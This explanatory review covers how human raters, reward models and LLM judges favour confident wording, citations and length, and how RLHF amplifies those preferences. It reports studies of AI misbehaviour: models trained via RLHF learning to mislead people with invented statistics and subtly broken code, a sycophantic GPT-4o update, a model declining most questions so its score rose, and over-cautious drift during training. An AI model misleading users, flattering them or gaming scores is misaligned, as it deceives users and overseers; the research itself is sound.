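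More worryingly, these players still made the right choice only 86% of the time in the last 30 rounds, when tone matched accuracy perfectly. In the third version, where five early right answers were hedged, players recovered to 98%. A few confident mistakes seem to have done more lasting damage than a few needless hedges. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who were not trying, so other users may do worse.

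### The confidence heuristic

Long before people began rating chatbots, psychologists had studied the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and in the two experiments that examined perceived knowledge, confidence affected how much they thought each adviser knew.

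But confidence can make a person less credible once people discover a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on how people judge witnesses. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes one about a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible than the unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

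MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain this as a reasonable use of limited information. With nothing else to go on, people assume that a speaker's confidence is a valid cue to accuracy. When they can see how well that confidence matches the speaker's record, they judge by the match instead. People seem to have to learn this skill. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six used both confidence and accuracy to judge a speaker, but only adults marked speakers down for poor calibration.

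The students who preferred the overconfident adviser do not quite fit this explanation, because one of the two advisers was better calibrated. Calibration was probably harder to see, since one exposed mistake is obvious but comparing a series of percentage forecasts with what happened to the stocks takes work. However, *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, though not when other cues suggested that the outcome was fairly certain.

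Most people who rate language models, like someone who has just met a witness, have no track record against which to judge the speaker's confidence. They see one or two answers from an unnamed model, and nobody tells them afterwards which claims were false. Because the names are hidden, raters also can't learn that a particular model's "I'm sure" is a poor guide to its accuracy.

### Reliance in other languages

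Nearly all of this evidence comes from English speakers, and languages differ in how often people hedge. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, repeated the reliance task with bilingual speakers. For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 people saw 30 geography questions in that language and 30 in English, each with the opening of a model's answer. Since the same people did the task in both languages, differences between individuals cannot explain the results.

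People relied on confidently worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, probably because hedging is so common in Japanese that it signals less doubt. Raters may therefore penalize hedging less in Japanese than in English, although this study measured reliance and did not ask anyone to grade answers.

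The English figure of 66% is well below the nearly 90% in the earlier experiment. The two studies used different phrases and different kinds of participants, so the gap mainly shows that no single reliance rate holds for all users. In both studies, people relied heavily on plain statements, and in the later one they relied on them even more than on strengthened ones.

Rathi and colleagues also tested how often models were wrong when they sounded certain. They gave three models translated exam questions and asked for an expression of confidence with each answer. In English, GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its strongly worded answers, compared with 38% for Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were slightly more accurate than its others, but Llama's accuracy was about the same however confident it sounded, so the same phrase can be weak evidence of accuracy from one model and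 no evidence from another.

To estimate the risk to users, the researchers multiplied how often people relied on answers with strengtheners by how often such answers were wrong. The result was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese for GPT-4o, and 25% and 55% for Llama 3.1 8B. Reliance was measured on geography questions, but errors were measured on exam questions. The figures also cover only strongly worded answers, and GPT-4o hedged most of its Japanese answers, so they do not show that Japanese users face more risk per answer overall.

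### Citations and the appearance of evidence

Citations can also make an answer look accurate. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. They collected more than 12,000 votes over seven weeks in 2025, then added features of the answers, such as the number of citations, to the Bradley-Terry model. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, on the same log-odds scale as a model's strength. Between two equally strong models, the one with a one-unit advantage in citations on the paper's normalised scale should therefore win about 55% of votes.

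The researchers then asked whether the cited pages supported the claims. They used language models to break about 800 conversations into claims and label each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters seemed to value them almost equally. Contradicting citations had no clear effect. When a citation was irrelevant, the mismatch was often subtle, such as a page on a related topic or a claim that went slightly beyond its source, and a voter would have had to open the page to notice.

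Miroyan and colleagues stress that the link between more citations and more votes is a correlation. Models that retrieve more material also cite more pages, and voters may have liked the extra material. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse than others, while those that cited technical sites, blogs and social media did slightly better. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia pages were often too broad for the question or too old for questions about current events.

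Scientists judging scientific answers behaved differently. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 20,000 votes on answers about research literature. The initial voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The table compares the coefficients from the two sites.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
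|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

On SciArena, the number of citations hardly mattered. Supporting citations helped an answer, and irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt it by about the same amount. Length also had less influence than on Search Arena, where people strongly preferred longer answers. That preference agrees with earlier work that Search Arena cites, including a study by Steyvers and colleagues, but the length coefficient fell to 0.156 when people were only looking up a fact.

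Expertise is the obvious explanation for the contrast, but the two sites also differ in other ways. On SciArena, both models received the same retrieved papers, and the site removed most formatting, so voters had fewer superficial differences to react to. An answer with bad citations may also have had other faults that the researchers noticed. Expertise is also narrow. Three members of the SciArena team reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community and could not judge 17 of them because they did not know the subject.

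### Why tone matters more to some raters

The results are easier to reconcile if raters treat tone as one piece of evidence among several. Tone will then matter most to a rater who has little other evidence. Based on the accuracy rates from 2023, a strengthened answer has a 53% chance of being right and a hedged one 32%, so a rater who knows nothing else should be 21 percentage points more confident in the strengthened answer.

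Now suppose the rater does a quick check whose result is 20 times as likely if the answer is right as if it is wrong. If the check is independent of tone, Bayes' rule multiplies both answers' odds of being right by 20. The hedged answer now has a 90% chance of being right and the strengthened one 96%, so tone makes a difference of only about five percentage points. If the result were 200 times as likely instead of 20, the difference would fall below one point.

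The trivia players were the least able to check an answer, because the researchers chose capitals that few people know and, in the basic task, hid the answers. Voters on Search Arena could have opened the cited pages but had little reason to. The scientists on SciArena often knew the field, which made a misplaced citation easier to recognise. Checking is easiest for a rater with a reference answer. The human graders in Thakur and colleagues' trivia study had one, and they almost always agreed. That study did not vary the tone, but such high agreement leaves little room for tone to change a verdict.

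Giving raters evidence doesn't help if they don't use it. The crowdworkers who missed inconsistencies in confident summaries could compare them with the original article, and they could check other claims with a search engine. With under three minutes for each pair of answers, many of them probably judged the answers by how they sounded.

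## What does a reward model learn from human raters, and what does training on it do?

Developers use raters' choices to train new models as well as to rank finished ones. A reward model trained on those choices reflects the raters' preferences, including any dislike of answers that sound unsure. RLHF then trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the language model.

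### From pairs of answers to a single score

Developers usually start with a language model that already follows instructions. As Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, they replace its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then give it many prompts, each with an answer that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected, and adjust the model to reduce this loss:

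loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here *r* is the score for an answer, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Arena's leaderboard uses the same Bradley-Terry formula to compare two models instead of two answers.

As with Arena scores, only the gap between the two answers' scores matters. If the scores are equal, the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being the rater's choice, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer is two points ahead, its predicted chance is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. If it is two points behind, the loss is 2.13. The pairs that the model predicts worst therefore change it most.

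A trained reward model is cheap and fast, and it normally gives the same text the same score every time. Leng and colleagues used 20,480 prompts in a training run they had scaled down to fit their computers. At three minutes per answer, a person would need more than 1,000 hours to grade one answer to each prompt, and larger runs can require millions of scores.

The reward model gives a score without reasons, so a developer can't tell whether an answer lost points for an error or for its phrasing. An ordinary reward model also can't look anything up, so it can use only the text it is given and whatever knowledge the original language model retained.

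### How a dislike of hedges becomes a penalty

Suppose raters compare "It's Port Vila" with "I'm not certain, but maybe Port Vila" and choose the plain version 54.5% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found roughly the same margin, nine percentage points, in real preference data. The reward model's average loss is lowest when its predicted probability matches the raters' 54.5%, so it learns to score the plain version ln(0.545 / 0.455) = 0.18 points higher.

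If raters show the same preference when the question is about Palau or Mauritania, a general penalty on "I'm not certain" and "maybe" reduces the loss on all these pairs, because the same hedging words recur in them. Recognising Port Vila helps only with questions about Vanuatu.

The penalty for hedging can outweigh accuracy when raters are poor judges of the facts. If they choose Port Vila over Luganville 60% of the time, the right city is worth 0.41 points. Assuming that the two effects add, a hedged "Port Vila" still beats a plain "Luganville" by about 0.22 points. But if raters choose correctly only 52% of the time, the right city is worth 0.08 points, and the plain wrong answer wins by 0.10.

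### Testing reward models for the penalty

Zhou and colleagues looked for this penalty in a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. OpenAssistant had trained the model on the same four preference datasets in which raters mildly disfavoured hedges. The researchers tested it with 183 questions about capital cities and 30 common phrasings. They say the model scored an opening phrase, such as "I think it's".

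Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements with strengtheners such as "I'm sure" scored 0.82, and hedged statements scored −1.86. The paper calls this a bias towards certainty, but saying "I'm sure" also lowered the score compared with saying nothing about confidence. The raters' choices followed the same order.

The size of the penalty is harder to explain. Under the standard formula, a gap of 5.9 points between plain statements and hedges means that raters should choose the plain version 99.7% of the time, far more often than they did in the data. The mismatch is possibly because the model was trained on complete answers, so its scores for opening phrases may be unreliable. The test also covers only one model, from 2023 or earlier. The test is better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size.

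Leng and colleagues ran a more controlled test using answers from RewardBench, a test set in which each prompt has a better answer and a worse one. They made two copies of each answer and added a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse one.

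In another version, the researchers attached a low confidence score to the better answer and a high one to the worse answer. The models then preferred the worse answer substantially more often, so the added scores could reverse a judgment that the models had otherwise made correctly.

The content was identical within each matched pair, so this is clear evidence of tone bias. But the test didn't include a third copy with no confidence score, so it cannot separate a reward for certainty from a penalty for doubt. A score out of ten is also a cruder signal than a phrase like "I'm not certain, but".

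### How reward models score on facts

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 reward models for *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench. Its factual section has 475 prompts, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the accurate answer highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers produced some of the answers by telling a language model to make subtle factual errors.

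The leading models in the paper's main table, excluding LLM judges, scored between 68.7% and 84.6% on this section. The best of them gave a false answer the top score on about one prompt in seven. These results are from June 2025, so newer models may do better.

Weaker reward models can do little better than guess. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports factual scores of 37.5% and 27.6% for two small models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers trained both in the standard way. Size alone does not explain these low scores, because a model with about three billion parameters scored 76.2% in the earlier tests.

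A model influenced by tone could still score well on this benchmark, because Malik and colleagues did not hold the wording fixed and accurate answers may also have sounded better. They labelled an answer only when two LLMs independently agreed on whether it was accurate, which excludes some disputed cases and leaves in any mistakes that both LLMs made.

The highest-scoring reward model is also not always the best one to use for training. Malik and colleagues found that results could get much worse when the reward model and the model being trained came from different families. They recommend building both from the same lineage.

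### How training enlarges a small bias

RLHF amplifies raters' preferences. If a plain answer always scores 0.18 points more than a hedged one, a model that maximises its score will stop hedging altogether, even though raters chose the hedged answer 45.5% of the time.

Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, give the usual objective:

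average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The solution to this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*r* / β) and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A smaller β shifts the probabilities further toward high-scoring answers.

Suppose the original model gives the hedged and plain versions of "Port Vila" equally often, and the reward gap is 0.18.

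| β | Hedged answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% |
| 0.1 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 3% |

With β at 1, the model hedges exactly as often as raters chose the hedge. With β at 0.1, the same mild preference leads it to drop most of its hedges. Real training rarely reaches this ideal solution, and the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, so these figures only illustrate how the bias grows as β falls.

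Comparisons of real models suggest the same thing. Zhou and colleagues tested three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and several versions of Meta's Llama 2. The versions without RLHF used more weakeners than strengtheners, and the RLHF versions did the opposite. Among the GPT-3 models, the reversal appeared between one trained on example answers and one trained with RLHF, so RLHF is the likely cause, though the released models may have differed in other ways too.

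Training can exaggerate other habits besides hedging. When Sun and colleagues trained a language model with a standard reward model, the language model's win rate peaked at around step 600 and then fell. Their examples show it becoming too cautious about safety. Training can make a model's answers unlike anything the reward model learned from, which makes the reward model's scores less reliable.

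Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of plausible scores for each answer. Training then subtracts points when the score is uncertain. This sustained the improvement for longer and produced a higher peak win rate.

However, it would probably not remove a bias that most raters share. Sun and colleagues tested their method by reversing some of the preference labels. The model's uncertainty rose as the share of reversed labels approached half, then fell once most labels were reversed. A consistent dislike of hedges would likewise look like a reliable preference.

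### Wrong answers that people believe

A model may earn a high reward with a trick that people would notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF also leads people to accept more of a model's wrong answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Participants in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

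The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. They chose this rule because their participants also relied on simple tests.

RLHF raised people's approval of the outputs by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in the two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

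| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Reduced effort does not explain the change. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on outputs produced after RLHF. With the first reward model, readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

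The time limit probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which few people can read carefully in three minutes. Many participants must have relied on the model's argument because they could not check it properly. The experiment also used small models, with about seven billion parameters, so its percentages may not apply to current systems.

The study did not measure assertiveness, and its examples suggest that RLHF changed more than tone. The arguments became more consistent, and their invented or cherry-picked evidence became more convincing. In one case, a participant accepted a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. The programs became harder to read and often passed every test the participants wrote, despite containing errors.

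Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actually correct outputs. The models became correct more often, and their remaining wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### When training rewards agreement

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too sycophantic. A sycophantic model flatters users or agrees with them when it should not. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

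OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this GPT-4o update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

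OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it three days later.

The episode shows that adding a reward for user approval can contribute to a harmful change while the usual measures improve. It is only indirect evidence about confident wording, because a model can agree with someone in a hesitant tone. The explanation is also OpenAI's own early assessment. The company changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that separates their effects.

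In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) attempted a controlled experiment by training Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, to agree with wrong answers placed in the prompts. The model gained a point for agreeing, lost one for disagreeing and could gain up to half a point more for using words such as "certainly" and "definitely".

Sahoo then measured calibration on 1,000 exam questions, using the probability the model assigned to its chosen option as its confidence. To calculate the calibration error, he grouped answers by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. The error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after ordinary training on correct answers and 0.103 after sycophancy training. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38 and 0.41).

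The paper's title therefore claims much more than its results show. The training may have been too weak, since the original model corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts. The measure could also have missed a change in tone, because a model can start writing "certainly" without changing the probabilities it gives to exam options. Because the reward was a hand-written rule, the study provides little evidence about what a model would learn from human raters.

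### Rewarding calibration

How sure a model sounds can be separated from how good its answers are. Hosking and colleagues found that Cohere's Command matched Llama 2's quality scores while sounding less assertive. Leng and colleagues showed that developers can change the reward for stated confidence without losing much quality. Leng and colleagues' two methods both modify PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers commonly use for RLHF.

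PPO-M corrects the reward model. Leng and colleagues attached high and low confidence scores to both answers in each training pair. They trained the reward model to favour high confidence on the preferred answer and low confidence on the rejected one.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score afterwards. It removes the stated confidence, scores the remaining answer and compares the result with a running average of recent scores:

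adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the average score is 1. An answer that scores 2 receives a reward of 2.8 if it states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0 receives −0.8 if it states 90% confidence and 0.8 if it states 10%. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the answer scores above average.

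The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The middle three columns come from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with the model answering directly. "Discrimination" is the probability that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. MT-Bench measures conversation quality out of ten.

| Training | Calibration error | Discrimination | Accuracy | MT-Bench |
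|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.208 | 0.59 | 71.8% | 7.34 |
| Standard PPO | 0.173 | 0.58 | 76.4% | 8.00 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 0.222 | 0.51 | 77.5% | 7.81 |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.56 | 77.1% | 8.05 |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.58 | 77.0% | 7.87 |

Calibration was worst in the third row, where some training prompts asked for a confidence score but the reward remained uncorrected. Both corrections reduced the calibration error substantially, with little change in accuracy or conversation quality.

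Discrimination, the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, was the same under PPO-C as under standard PPO on this test, so most of the gain probably came from stating a more suitable level of confidence overall. Results on other tests were mixed, and some showed better discrimination. The model also had a lower calibration error on this test after standard PPO than before RLHF, so RLHF does not increase calibration error on every test.

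PPO-M treats the raters' choice as the better answer, and PPO-C relies on the reward model's score. Neither method uses a list of correct answers, so if raters prefer "It's Luganville", both will teach the model to be confident in that answer.

### Rewarding verified correctness

Developers can avoid that problem by rewarding answers that pass a factual check. This works best when the check is reliable, as it often is in mathematics. Open-ended answers are harder to check. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five methods for training models to be more accurate and applied all five to the same Llama model, with disappointing results.

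One of the methods, KnowRL, gives two points for a correct answer, one for declining to answer and minus one for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, attempting it earns 3*p* − 1 points on average. On that part of the reward, answering scores higher on average than declining only when *p* is above two-thirds. Human ratings usually create the opposite incentive, because refusing a reasonable request lowers the score.

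The released KnowRL model declined to answer most of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its published score excludes refusals, so the score rose partly because the model answered fewer questions. Another method rewarded claims with supporting evidence even if they were unrelated to the question, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained irrelevant claims.

On four common tests, none of the methods did significantly better than the original model, except in two cases on long answers. Amatya and colleagues used only one eight-billion-parameter model for this comparison and gave one method about a tenth of its published training. Their results don't rule out larger gains from full-scale training, but they show that a reward for accuracy can also have loopholes.

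A real gain in accuracy may lower a model's preference ratings. In a separate test with larger models, the researchers reproduced the finding that a method called FLAME makes biographies more factual. FLAME's developers had reported no loss of helpfulness, with a 51.2% win rate against a conventionally trained model. In the reproduction, an LLM judge preferred the FLAME model only 37.7% of the time.

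## How does a language model judge answers, and how far can its verdicts be trusted?

The verdict against FLAME came from an LLM judge, so it is only as reliable as that judge. An LLM judge is easy to set up because, unlike a reward model, it needs only written instructions and no special training. People can easily overlook its errors because it gives a fluent explanation with every verdict.

### One judging call

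To compare two answers, a program fills in a template and sends it to the judge as a prompt. With the template that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023, a call goes like this:

1. The prompt asks the judge to be impartial and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also warns against favouring an answer for its position or length.
2. The user's question follows, then the two answers, labelled A and B. For questions with a known solution, a variant adds a reference answer.
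3. The judge writes a short comparison and ends with A, B or a tie, in a fixed format.
4. The program searches the reply for the verdict and records it.

Accuracy is one of six criteria, and the template does not rank them. If A is a bare "It's Port Vila" and B is an elegant paragraph about Luganville, the instructions don't require the judge to rule against B. Pointwise rating uses a similar template, in which the judge sees one answer and scores it from 1 to 10.

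The last step can also fail if the program can't read the judge's reply. When Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B, a small open model, as a judge, this happened with 22.5% to 78.8% of its replies, depending on the prompt. Larger models rarely have this problem today.

The answers can also mislead the judge. In one example, the question asked for the total cost of some books. GPT-4 gave the correct total, $280, when asked separately. As a judge, it correctly listed the three subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but gave their sum as $295, the same wrong total as answer B.

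Zheng and colleagues tested two remedies on ten maths questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced this to 6. When it solved the problem in a separate call and then received its own solution as a reference answer, it failed in 3. The sample is tiny, and the quality of the reference answer depends on the model that wrote it.

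### The second call, with the order swapped

In another example, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred A for being more detailed and covering a wider range of topics. When the researchers swapped the answers, GPT-4 preferred B and praised it for the same two qualities.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip as a change in the judge's preferred answer when the two answers trade places. Finding one normally requires calling the judge a second time with the answers swapped. The paper describes a way to predict flips from the judge's internal activity during the first call, but it works only if the developer has access to the model's internals.

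Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge preferred the same answer in both orders, and called conflicting verdicts a tie. The alternative, which takes half as many calls, is to judge each pair once and randomise the order, as Arena does for its voters.

The tie rule loses information because it groups pairs of equally good answers with pairs that the judge could not settle. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of this information by also recording whether the judge chose the first or the last answer both times.

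Swapping the order of the answers removes only the influence of position. A judge biased against hedging will reject "I'm not certain, but maybe Port Vila" in both orders, so its two verdicts will agree.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

The case for LLM judges began with MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, that Zheng and colleagues wrote in eight categories, such as writing, maths and the humanities. Six models answered them, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers and cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers counted these voters as experts. They also had LLM judges compare the answers behind 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena.

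Agreement here is the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one of each kind, give the same verdict. The MT-Bench figures below are for the first question in each conversation.

| Who is compared | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% |
| Two experts, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and voters, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

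The well-known claim that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time comes from the right-hand column. That column leaves out every comparison in which the person or GPT-4 declared a tie, or in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were shown in the opposite order. On MT-Bench, this removed 36% of the votes.

Ties also explain much of the low kappa that Norman and colleagues later reported for a judge on MT-Bench. They give the judge 85% agreement but a kappa of only about 0.48, and attribute the difference to agreement by chance. However, their 85% excludes ties, while their kappa apparently includes them. Without ties, there are two possible verdicts and 50% agreement by chance, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. With ties, agreement is 66%, against 33% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.49.

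GPT-4 agreed with experts slightly more often than they agreed with one another, but this does not make it a better judge. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, while a judge that picks A matches two of the three people. A judge that usually sides with the majority can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Agreement also rose from 70% when the models being compared were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal.

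None of these figures measures factual accuracy. If an expert and GPT-4 both chose a false answer, the study counted that as agreement. When experts disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The reasoning may have identified real mistakes or just been persuasive.

### The judges of 2026

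Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4 as judges. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested in March and April 2026 included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The 21 also included older models still widely used as judges, such as GPT-4o. Price is one reason to choose a smaller judge. GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

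The table shows how often six of the judges agreed with experts' preferences on MT-Bench, excluding ties, and how often they chose the answer labelled correct on JudgeBench. Position bias measures how far one position's share of wins was from 50%, so 0.125 means the favoured position won 62.5% of the time.

| Judge | Experts' preference | Correct answer | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 0.045 |
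| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 80.4% | 0.125 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 0.083 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.004 |

Language model judges agree with experts about as often as they did in 2023, probably because the experts' disagreements with one another limit how high agreement can go. The judges differ far more in how well they recognise correct answers. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o made more than seven times as many mistakes as Claude Opus 4.6.

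Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several other models to make the judges comparable. These models might judge better with reasoning on.

### Position and length

Position matters most when the answers are hard to tell apart. Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. When the order was swapped, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. But when GPT-3.5's answers were paired with those of LLaMA-13B, GPT-4 was consistent 98.8% of the time.

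Stronger judges flip less often. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, flipped on 32% of them, while four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model flipped on 11.7–14.7%. The newest of the four had the highest rate, 14.7%, so upgrading a judge does not necessarily make it steadier.

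Judges can also favour longer answers, even when the extra text adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

Recent evidence on whether length affects judges' verdicts looks contradictory. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict for any of their 21 judges, and they conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially. But Yang and colleagues added meaningless padding to answers and measured a bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

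The padding test measures length bias better than a correlation does, because it changes an answer's length without changing its content. In ordinary answers, length varies with quality, so a correlation cannot separate their effects. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in three of four judges, but not in Skywork. The paper warns that choosing a judge by its agreement with people can hide such differences.

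### Do judges prefer their own answers?

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is much harder to measure. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues said they had too little data to draw a conclusion.

A judge may favour its own answers because they are better. Even a preference for its own wrong answers may not be bias towards its own output, because a judge that would wrongly answer "Luganville" will prefer that answer from any model.

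*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a baseline that allows for this. On questions where the judge's own answer is wrong, researchers measure how often it votes for that answer and how often it votes for a wrong answer from a comparable model, and they count only the difference as self-preference.

Studies disagree on whether recent judges favor their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave its own work an average score of 5.78 and other models' work 4.92. Claude Opus 4.7 also scored its own work higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own lower. These comparisons did not control for other differences between the texts, and the paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared under controlled conditions.

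*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports that every judge it tested favored its own answers. Strict and generous judges use a scale differently, so the paper relies on ranks, comparing where a judge places its own answer with where other judges place the same answer. The choice of measure matters a great deal. One judge, Terra, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the comparison with other judges would suggest, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

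This comparison is fairer, but it may not fully solve the Luganville problem. A judge with unusual medical beliefs will rank its own answer higher than other judges do simply because it agrees with what the answer says.

Some judges seem to favour machine-written text in general. Fang and colleagues had nine small models compare human summaries of articles with machine-written ones of about the same length, showing each pair in both orders. The judges rarely chose the human summary both times, even when the other summary came from a model with only one billion parameters. But nobody independently rated the summaries' quality, so some of the machine-written ones may have been better.

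### Consistent verdicts can be wrong

A model with its randomness turned down will repeat its mistakes as consistently as its correct verdicts, so getting identical verdicts when rerunning a judge on the same answers doesn't show that the judge is accurate. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability, despite having the strongest position bias and one of the lowest scores for recognising correct answers.

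*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small language model judges with nine human raters. The judges and raters scored the same 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each judge did so three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5 7B on 92.3%. But the correlation with the average human score was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Llama's scores were also 23 points higher than the human scores on average.

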